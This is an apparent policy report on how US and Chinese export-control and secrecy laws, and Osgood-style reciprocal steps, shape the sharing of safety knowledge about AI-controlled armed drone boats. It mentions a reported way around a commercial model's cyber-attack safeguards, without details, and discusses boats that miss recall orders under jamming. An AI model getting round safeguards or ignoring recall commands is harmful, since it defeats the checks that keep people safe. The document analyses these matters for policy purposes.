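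B now knows which fault to look for. A withholds how it trained the boat, how often the fault appeared in tests and how it plans to correct the fault. B will still notice that A took up to nine minutes to react and that two recalls failed, which could help B in a war. A could have left out the failed recalls, but B might then have waited for A to recall the boat as it approached one of B's ships.

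## Export controls and secrecy laws

A's last message suggested that B test whether its boats stop when an order expires. Suppose A is the United States and B is China. An American naval officer could send that advice with the right approval, but an engineer at the company that builds the boats would need a licence to give it to the Chinese navy. She could go to prison for wilfully giving it without one, even if she had read it in a published paper.

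### Technology with civilian uses

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with civilian uses, including many that armed forces also use. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce, use or repair a product. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Most technology is not on the bureau's control list, and a company can usually send it to China without a licence unless a special rule applies, such as the one on military intelligence.

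A conversation inside the United States can also count as an export. Under the deemed-export rule, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, other than a permanent resident, has exported it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a release has to reveal the technology. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. By that reasoning, Chinese officers who watched a sealed test of an American model and saw only "pass" or "fail" would probably not have received any technology.

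The EAR exclude information that anyone can obtain, for example from a journal, a website or an open conference. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A laboratory loses this second exclusion if it accepts limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons, as most laboratories that work on weapons do.

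### Helping with a weapon

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control "technical data" about weapons, meaning the information needed to design, build, test, operate or modify anything on the US Munitions List. An armed drone boat would almost certainly be on that list. Technical data does not include public information, general engineering principles or general descriptions of what a system does.

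The ITAR also control "defence services", which include helping foreigners to design, test or use a weapon. Such help requires approval even if it uses only public information. For example, an engineer can publish a paper on how to penalise boundary crossings in training, and the Chinese navy can read it. But if its officers ask her which penalty would suit their own boats, her answer is a defence service and requires approval.

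The US State Department normally refuses licences for China. Congress suspended them after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, though the president can lift the suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest.

The US government has punished companies for sharing an analysis of a failure. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed seconds after launch. Loral led a review of the Chinese investigation and sent the review's findings to China without a licence. American officials feared that the findings would also make Chinese missiles more reliable, and the affair helped lead to the Cox committee. Loral settled the charges in 2002 for $20 million. By then Congress had required a licence for American help with such investigations.

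Export controls mainly bind companies, universities and individuals. They exempt some transfers by the government itself, so secrecy rules and a statute on contacts with China's armed forces matter more for a naval officer acting on orders.

### Secrets and military contacts

Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, U.S. officials can classify information about a weapon's capabilities or vulnerabilities if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They may not classify a report to hide an error or avoid embarrassment. However, an incident report on why an uncrewed boat did not respond to a recall command will usually contain a real vulnerability, which may justify classifying it.

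US officials can share classified information with a foreign government without declassifying it, but the National Disclosure Policy requires that the disclosure clearly benefit the United States and that the recipient protect the information about as well as the United States does. The United States has signed agreements on such protection with many allies and partners, but not with China.

The US Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists. No comparable statute covers AI, so the president could release a report on an AI weapon without asking Congress.

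Congress has limited contacts with the Chinese military since it passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000, a few months after the Cox Report appeared. Section 1201 bars the Secretary of Defense from authorising an exchange that would "create a national security risk due to an inappropriate exposure" in any of twelve areas. These areas include nuclear operations, surveillance, military technology transfers, classified information and access to the department's laboratories. The section exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work.

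The word "inappropriate" leaves the secretary wide discretion. The two militaries have continued to discuss safety at sea under their 1998 maritime agreement, and a warning about a stray boat would fit easily into those talks. Section 1201 does not bind the State Department. Congress has been blunter with Russia, repeatedly forbidding the Pentagon since 2014 to spend money on bilateral military cooperation.

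### Model weights and rented chips

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The United States first put them on its export control list in January 2025, in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, exporters needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to any country. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not think any existing model had reached that level. The rule excluded published weights and the weights of closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful published model.

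The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The rule remained in the regulations until a new rule of 19 November 2026 removed it, including its entry for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

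The control list therefore no longer has an entry specific to model weights. This changes little for military AI, because the model on a drone boat would have been far too small to meet the 2025 threshold, and the ITAR cover software made for a weapon regardless of its size.

The November rule is mainly about chips. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced ones but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre gives a company based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about as much as 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. A licence is also necessary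 when remote access is used to train or supply models for such customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Before the tightening, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) had relaxed the rules for some chip exports to China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

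BIS's authority to issue the November rule is doubtful. The bureau used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had itself supported a bill to give it that authority. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

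The limit would affect a large computing cluster that the two countries shared for safety research, but it would have little effect on testing a drone boat's AI model, which might need only one chip.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off access to AI models that were already in public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order on 12 June requiring the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

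Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyber attacks. The company replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method made the model work as a cyber weapon.

The order came in an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public notice. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. According to Harvard Law Review, answering a prompt probably does not release a model, because the user never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But engineers can also reverse-engineer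 compiled software, and the deemed-export rule excludes it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's legal framework plausible and thinks it fits weights best. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the argument for the government's side that export controls have always covered software and know-how as well as goods.

Four House members asked the Commerce Department what standards it had applied and how a company could get such an order lifted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

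Commerce had lifted the order by then. On 26 June it let named organisations use Mythos again, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

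The dispute was about cyber attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about safety exchanges. But it shows how much the outcome depends on officials, who took one evening to stop foreigners from using two models and allowed it again 18 days later. Rozenshtein also warns that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the fault that worries the government.

### China's rules

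China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military products, dual-use items and other goods, technologies and services that affect national security. Like the American deemed-export rule, it can apply inside the country when a Chinese citizen or organisation gives a controlled item to a foreigner. Only approved companies may export military products.

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, Beijing added algorithms that recommend content to individual users to the catalogue. This gave it a say over the sale. It could restrict an AI safety method just as quickly if it wanted something in return.

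Secrecy law matters more for a navy than export controls do. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets covers defence and the activities of the armed forces, and officials need approval to give such secrets to foreigners. A revision that took effect in May 2024 added "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts exports of "important data" and leaves military data to separate rules set by the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. So in both countries, the leader who agreed to an exchange could also authorise most of it.

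### Four disclosures

The two legal systems treat the same four disclosures in broadly similar ways.

| Disclosure | From the United States to China | From China to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper on keeping boats inside a boundary | Nothing | Nothing, once any secrecy review is over |
| A private briefing on how to test for the fault | A licence for a company, or official approval for an officer | Military approval, and a licence if the technology is controlled |
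| A classified report on a boat that ignored its recall | Declassification of at least a short version | Approval to release a state secret |
| A trained component that keeps an armed boat in its zone | A presidential waiver and a licence, and in practice a new agreement | A military export licence, and in practice a new agreement |

The paper needs no licence because it is public, and its authors can present it at an open conference with Chinese officers in the audience. If they work for the Navy or one of its contractors, they need a security review before they publish.

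Whether a briefing is allowed depends on who gives it and what it is about. An American university could probably explain an unpublished test for civilian software agents to a Chinese university without a licence, though it would have to check that the Bureau of Industry and Security has not restricted that university. A company that explained how to test armed boats would be providing a defence service, and the State Department would refuse the licence under its current policy. A naval officer would need approval to disclose the information, and the Pentagon would have to decide that the exposure was not inappropriate. Diplomats could pass on one general sentence about expired orders more easily than the Navy could hold a two-day workshop.

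The failure report would be hard to share in full. It includes how much jamming makes a boat miss its recall, and the United States has no agreement with China on protecting such secrets. Officials could declassify a short version, no fuller than A's first message about its stray boat, but they would have to settle this in advance because a duty officer with nine minutes cannot wait for a committee. The nuclear accidents agreement of 1971 shows that no new statute is necessary, since President Nixon's government concluded it without a Senate vote.

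**The trained component** faces the most obstacles. Software made for an armed boat is on the Munitions List, so the president would first have to lift the suspension for China. If the engineers trained the component on classified encounters, they might have to treat its weights as classified too, because it is hard to show what others could learn from them about the training. The Pentagon would find it hard to call the transfer an appropriate exposure, because military technology transfers are one of the twelve areas. Congress could remove the doubt with a new statute. The president might be able to act without one, but would be very unlikely to do so outside a formal agreement.

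A state can avoid many of these restrictions by publishing its safety methods. If an American laboratory released a general-purpose monitor for software agents, with its weights, China could download it and adapt it to its boats. The law makes it easier to give a safety method to everyone than to one rival. Publishing removes the suspicion of secret favours, but it also gives the method to third countries and criminals.

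### Whether the laws stop the right exchanges

The best argument against the present rules is that they ignore what the advice is for. Advice on getting a boat to stop at a boundary counts as a defence service, just as advice on hitting a frigate does. An engineer who is unsure what the rules allow risks prison only if she speaks, so she will keep quiet about harmless things too. The rules affect private experts most, although these experts often know more about a fault than the officials who are free to discuss it.

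The rules may also be worse at stopping theft than at stopping conversation. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that criticised the order against Anthropic, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as serial numbers that inspectors can trace. If that is right, a spy can still copy a model file, which has no such chokepoint, while law-abiding engineers stop talking to each other. The argument is weaker for weapon details, which navies keep on closed networks and do not offer to customers over the internet.

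The Loral case, however, shows that the purpose of help does not reliably predict its effects. The company wanted to know why a rocket had crashed, but its findings could have served a missile programme. Fixing a boat that strays could likewise make it more useful to a military. If reliability adds to military power, a rule that stops American engineers from repairing Chinese weapons serves its purpose.

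The rules also fit the risks fairly well. They do not restrict public ideas, and they are strictest with trained components, which give away the most capability. The executive can usually permit what the rules forbid. Officials cited a treaty as a reason not to help China with nuclear locks, but did not cite it as a reason not to help France. The law therefore slows safety cooperation between rivals without preventing it altogether. It also keeps private experts out and gives officials a respectable reason to refuse cooperation they do not want.

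### A safety exemption

American export law already contains a model for an exemption. Since 2022 its controls on technology for breaking into computers have not applied to people who report a vulnerability to those able to fix it, or who exchange the information needed to respond to a cyber incident. Without that exemption, a researcher who found a flaw might have needed a licence to warn a foreign company about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also exempts technology that companies share while writing international standards, partly because American firms were staying away from meetings where Chinese companies under export restrictions were present.

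For military AI, the narrowest version would cover warnings. The State Department could declare that it is not a defence service to tell a foreign government that a weapon is out of control, where it is and how to stay safe. Congress could add preventing unauthorised attacks to section 1201, alongside search and rescue. The United States would give up very little military advantage, and a contractor's engineer could join the call when the duty officer does not understand the fault.

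A wider exemption would also cover descriptions of faults and of the kinds of tests that find them. It should list what people may share, and it should exclude models, training data, sensor details and test scores. An exemption for anything "intended to improve safety" would be easy to abuse, because a company could call any better targeting system a safety measure, even though that would only sometimes be true. Even with its exclusions, the wider exemption would help China trust its boats and send out more of them, so officials would need to review it after a trial period.

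A general exemption for alignment techniques is much harder to defend. The harm from sharing them depends on whether the rival is holding boats back and what it plans to do with those boats, and regulators cannot know either when they write the rule. Case-by-case decisions, which NSCAI proposed for an AI counterpart to the nuclear lock, suit these techniques better.

None of these changes would protect a Chinese officer who answered an American warning. The officer would need a standing order from the Central Military Commission that allows describing a failure before superiors decide whether it is a state secret.

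## The order in which rivals could exchange safety knowledge

Even where the law allows an exchange, one government has to go first, and it may get nothing back. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for reducing that risk, called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession and invites the other to reciprocate. If it does, the first side makes a larger one.

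### Osgood's plan

The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which Osgood explained the idea. Every military move by one side in the Cold War led the other to make a matching one. Osgood thought this habit could also work in reverse if the first move was peaceful in itself and gave the rival something to copy, such as withdrawing from some foreign bases.

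Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from the book. In short:

1. Take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates.
2. Vary the kind of step and where it takes place.
3. Keep the other side from predicting the next step.
4. Sincerely intend to reduce tension.
5. Announce each step publicly beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a reply.
6. Continue for a considerable time, even without an immediate reply.

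A state can follow both the first and last rules, which seem to conflict, by continuing to make small concessions while holding back larger ones. According to Bidgood, who studies nuclear diplomacy, Osgood published a longer list in 1980 that put much more emphasis on protecting a state whose rival does not cooperate.

The third rule is a poor fit for A and B. Two navies with armed drones in the same strait should avoid surprising each other, and a planned exchange of safety knowledge lets each know what to expect.

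### Kennedy's steps in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced in a speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. *Strategic Reassurance an Important Agenda* (The Diplomat, 2014) reports that two Soviet government newspapers with a combined circulation of 10 million printed the speech in full, and that Moscow stopped jamming an American broadcast of it. Within ten days, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had ordered a halt to production of strategic bombers, and the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

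The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied these months in *The Kennedy Experiment* and found that the exchange stalled by autumn, partly because it had gone so well. Hopes for further measures were too high, West Germany and other allies objected, and an American election was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to propose its own steps, which Washington had to answer or lose goodwill, so a state that starts such an exchange may not control where it leads.

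Kennedy was probably not following Osgood's plan. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said much later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers mention a copy of Osgood's book that someone in Michigan had sent him, but that doesn't show he read it. The steps could still have worked as Osgood predicted, and the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* counts them as a success for his approach.

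A bigger problem for that view is that both governments had other reasons to make a deal. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev had agreed to test-ban talks in Moscow before Kennedy gave the speech announcing them. An American telegram from the talks, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, reported that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues more broadly that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The treaty also left their weapons programmes largely intact. The National Security Archive observes that it helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

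Kennedy's announcement may have improved the mood and sped up the talks, but the case is weak evidence that small concessions can persuade a rival to accept something it did not already want.

### Bush and Gorbachev in 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its short-range nuclear weapons on land, remove them from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Koch (2012) writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that by the end of the next day no American bombers were on alert, for the first time in over 30 years. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October. Bush and Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, added more in January 1992. Sokov and Potter estimate in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that these initiatives removed at least 25,000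 short-range nuclear weapons from service.

Bush made his offer publicly, invited a reply, and went further after receiving one, as Osgood had advised. But his first step was very large, and he intended to take it whatever Moscow did.

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) describes several other reasons for the cuts. A failed coup in August had raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Both governments needed to save money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Both had also largely finished modernising their nuclear forces. Gorbachev had urged many of Bush's measures for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*, so agreeing to them was easy.

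Gorbachev made an earlier attempt in 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for five months and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but President Reagan never joined it. The United States was developing new nuclear weapons, and Reagan believed the Soviet Union had just finished its own tests. Gorbachev had also written to Reagan only a day before announcing the halt, which made it look like propaganda. In 1991, by contrast, Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television.

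Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival will interpret such steps correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. If they are right, GRIT works least well between the states that need it most. But they also think the 1985 halt helped revive the talks that led to the joint nuclear tests of 1988, so a step that the rival does not reciprocate may still help later.

These cases are too few to separate the method's effect from other factors, but they suggest that A should begin with something B already has a reason to do.

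### Why ten small steps are safer than one large one

Suppose rival states A and B each have safety knowledge worth 10 to the other, and a state that shares its knowledge loses 4 in military advantage. If both share everything at once, each gains 6. But each does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If B shares, A gets 10 by holding back and 6 by sharing. If B doesn't share, A gets 0 by holding back and −4 by sharing. Both therefore keep their knowledge, although both would be better off if both shared.

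Two rivals could divide the exchange into ten equal parts, with each side stopping for good if the other fails to deliver. A side gains 1 from each part it receives and loses 0.4 from each part it gives, so every completed step leaves each side 0.6 better off.

| Step at which A holds back | What A saves | What A forfeits in later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
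| 10 | 0.4 | 0 |

If A holds back at any step except the last, it loses more than it saves. Dividing the exchange into steps also means that A loses 0.4 instead of 4 if B cheats, which is less than A gains from one successful step.

Dividing an exchange into small steps does not always keep both states cooperating. If sharing all the knowledge reduced the giver's payoff by 6 instead of 4, a state that held back at the ninth step would avoid a loss of 0.6 and give up a gain of only 0.4.

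Even with the original figures, both sides gain by cheating at the tenth and last step, because nothing follows it. If each expects the other to cheat then, neither has anything to lose by cheating at the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. In laboratory games, people often cooperate until shortly before the end anyway, but a navy would be unwise to count on a rival doing the same.

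The problem is less serious if neither side knows which step will be the last. Let *q* be the chance, after each step, that there will be another. A can then expect later steps to bring it 0.6*q*/(1 − *q*) in total. This is at least as much as the 0.4 it could save by holding back if

*q* ≥ 0.4

In general, *q* must be at least the cost of a part divided by its value. Military AI may well meet this condition because new safety knowledge keeps emerging, whereas a fixed list of finished techniques would eventually run out. Each software update, sensor or mission can create new faults, so the navies will have more to tell each other for as long as their boats are at sea.

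Osgood's advice to make steps larger over time also makes cheating more tempting at the later steps. Bidgood cites an objection by the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler that a rival which behaves well when little is at stake may not do so when more is. Suppose four steps are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and carrying out each one means giving up an amount equal to 40 percent of its value. Cheating then saves 1.6 at the last step, compared with 0.4 at the first. B could cooperate on the smaller steps just to reach the last one and cheat there.

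### How knowledge differs from other concessions

Osgood wanted steps that a state could easily reverse if its rival did not respond. President George H. W. Bush could have reversed his 1991 decision to take US bombers off alert, but state A can't make state B forget how to train an AI-controlled boat. A should therefore take a step only if it would be content for the exchange to end there. A can also delay some details until they are much less useful to B. For example, if jamming made A's boats miss a recall order, A can fix the fault before sharing how it happened.

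The two sides also know different amounts. If A has ten useful things to teach and B has four, a one-for-one exchange ends after four steps. Both sides know this, so the problem of the last step arises again.

A could accept something other than techniques in return. B could provide evidence, such as failure rates for its boats, or access, such as letting A's officers watch a sealed test in port. It could also keep its armed boats farther from A's coast. B doesn't need better engineers than A to offer any of these. Bidgood and Revill point out that parallel unilateral steps suit states with dissimilar forces, because each can choose measures that fit its own circumstances. However, B may be reluctant to grant access, because the weaker side may have more faults to hide. Failure rates released after a delay are therefore an easier first request than an inspection.

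A also benefits directly if B's boats cause fewer accidents. If that benefit is worth 3 to A over the full exchange, A's net loss from sharing its knowledge falls from 4 to 1, and the chance of another step needs to be only 10 percent for A to keep sharing. If the benefit is worth more than 4, A should share even if B gives nothing.

It is also hard to tell whether the other side has sent its best work. B might offer a mediocre training method and keep a better one. If A recognises a poor contribution only half the time, B loses 0.3 on average by sending one at the ninth step, but saves 0.4.

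A should therefore start with knowledge it can check. It can compare B's incident report with its own radar recordings, which it should withhold until B has reported. It can try B's test method on its own boats to see whether the method finds faults. A training technique is much harder to judge, because it may fail on A's boats even if B shared it honestly.

### A possible order

These considerations suggest starting with exchanges that are cheap and easy to check. One plausible order has six steps.

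| Step | Example | How the receiver can check it | What the giver risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | What counts as "out of control" | Both sides classify the same incidents | Almost nothing |
| Incident notices | An armed boat has left its zone | Compare the notice with radar | Revealing that a boat failed |
| Test methods | Let an order expire during a chase | Try the test on its own boats | Making the rival's fleet more dependable |
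| Joint tests on a neutral system | Test an unarmed survey boat together | Both sides see the results | Revealing how its engineers work |
| Selected techniques | How to penalise boundary crossings in training | Months of training and trials | Improving the rival's weapons |
| Verification | Sealed tests of armed boats in port | Examine the equipment and repeat the tests | Revealing weaknesses |

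The nuclear initiatives of 1991 show why definitions should come first. Both governments promised to move some weapons into "central storage". Sokov and Potter explain that the Americans took this to mean places far from the bases where missiles, ships and aircraft were deployed, while the Russians meant any store run by the responsible department of their defence ministry, including stores at naval bases. Neither government had said how many weapons it started with, so outsiders could learn little from Russia's later claim to have cut its stockpile by 75 percent. A and B could look for similar gaps by separately classifying the same 20 imaginary incidents and comparing their answers.

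Incident notices come next because both navies need them and real incidents will show whether the definitions work. Test methods follow, since a navy that has reported its failures honestly is more likely to be open about how it looks for them.

The navies could run the joint tests on an unarmed survey boat that neither side built and whose software is public. This would avoid many of the legal restrictions on helping with weapons. Each side could plant ten faults in the boat's software for the other to find. Suppose B's engineers find eight faults, but A's engineers, using the method B gave them, find only three of similar difficulty. B may have kept part of the method back, or the method may depend on tacit knowledge. Either way, A learns that the written method is not enough before relying on it.

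Alignment techniques come late in the order because they could improve B's weapons and A can't take them back once it has shared them. Even at this stage, A should share only techniques that add little to a system's capabilities, and only if B seems to have most of its boats at sea already and doesn't seem to be planning an attack.

### Putting verification earlier

If verification came last, B would receive A's techniques before A could check anything about B's boats. B could then refuse inspections, and A would have nothing left to withhold.

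The 1991 initiatives support this worry. They included no verification, which allowed the dispute over storage to continue. Gorbachev had proposed a binding treaty on short-range weapons, with verification, but Washington was not ready to negotiate and the Soviet Union soon fell apart. From 1997 Russia and NATO exchanged figures on the percentage of weapons they had cut, but even that stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999. By waiting, the United States may have missed its best chance to get inspections.

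But demanding inspections too early can prevent any agreement. Khrushchev refused inspections in 1963, and the test ban treaty became possible because it allowed underground tests and so did not need inspections. A and B also lack a test computer that both could trust with their secrets. If they waited for one before sharing anything, they would have no incident notices in the meantime.

Verification is better placed after the first three steps and before the sharing of techniques. The navies could try out the test computer on the survey boat, where a leak would reveal nothing about their weapons. If the computer worked well enough, they could move on to sealed tests of armed boats. A could then share one technique at a time, each in return for another season of inspections. If no computer proved trustworthy, the exchange would stop after the joint tests, and A would not have shared any techniques.

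### How Washington and Beijing compare

The United States and China started with the second step, an incident channel, before publishing any shared definitions. Bessent's proposal to compare testing practices resembles the third step. The two governments have not announced any joint tests, exchanges of techniques or inspections for military AI.

They could still agree on definitions as cases arise, but discovering a disagreement during a crisis would be risky. Tong Zhao, in a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggests asking Beijing the questions whose answers determine whether its promise not to use nuclear weapons first is credible, instead of dismissing it. Washington could similarly ask what Xi means by human control of AI, and explain which military actions Bessent considers "major".

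The timing is poor for anything more ambitious. Bidgood and Revill think unilateral steps are more likely to succeed when weapons development has levelled off, but both countries are rapidly expanding their use of military AI. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* discusses reciprocal steps across the whole relationship and how volatile policies on trade and other issues are likely to affect them. These conditions favour small steps that would remain useful even if no others followed.

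### When to halt or reverse the exchange

A should decide in advance what would make it stop sharing test methods and techniques. It should stop if B's fleet is growing by a larger factor than its accident rate is shrinking, or if B's boats are moving closer to A's ports, because either could be a sign that A's help is making B bolder.

Concealment is another sign, but a single missing notice is weak evidence of it, because B may not have noticed the fault. Suppose an honest B fails to report one in ten of the incidents that A sees for itself. If A ended the exchange at the first missing notice, it would have a 65 percent chance of cutting off an honest B within ten incidents. If A waited for three missing notices out of ten, that chance would fall to 7 percent, and A would still detect a rival that hid half its incidents about 95 percent of the time.

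The most serious sign is that B is using what it has learned against A, for example by jamming A's boats at exactly the level that makes them miss recalls. A would then have to reverse as much of the exchange as it could by retraining its boats, changing their settings, ending inspections and leaving the causes of failures out of its reports, though it couldn't take back the knowledge it had shared.

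Political disputes can also end an exchange in which neither side has cheated, as the dispute over Kosovo did in 1999. A may want to cancel joint tests or meetings in protest, but it should keep sending urgent notices about armed boats that are out of control, because B is most likely to mistake such a boat for an attack during a political crisis.
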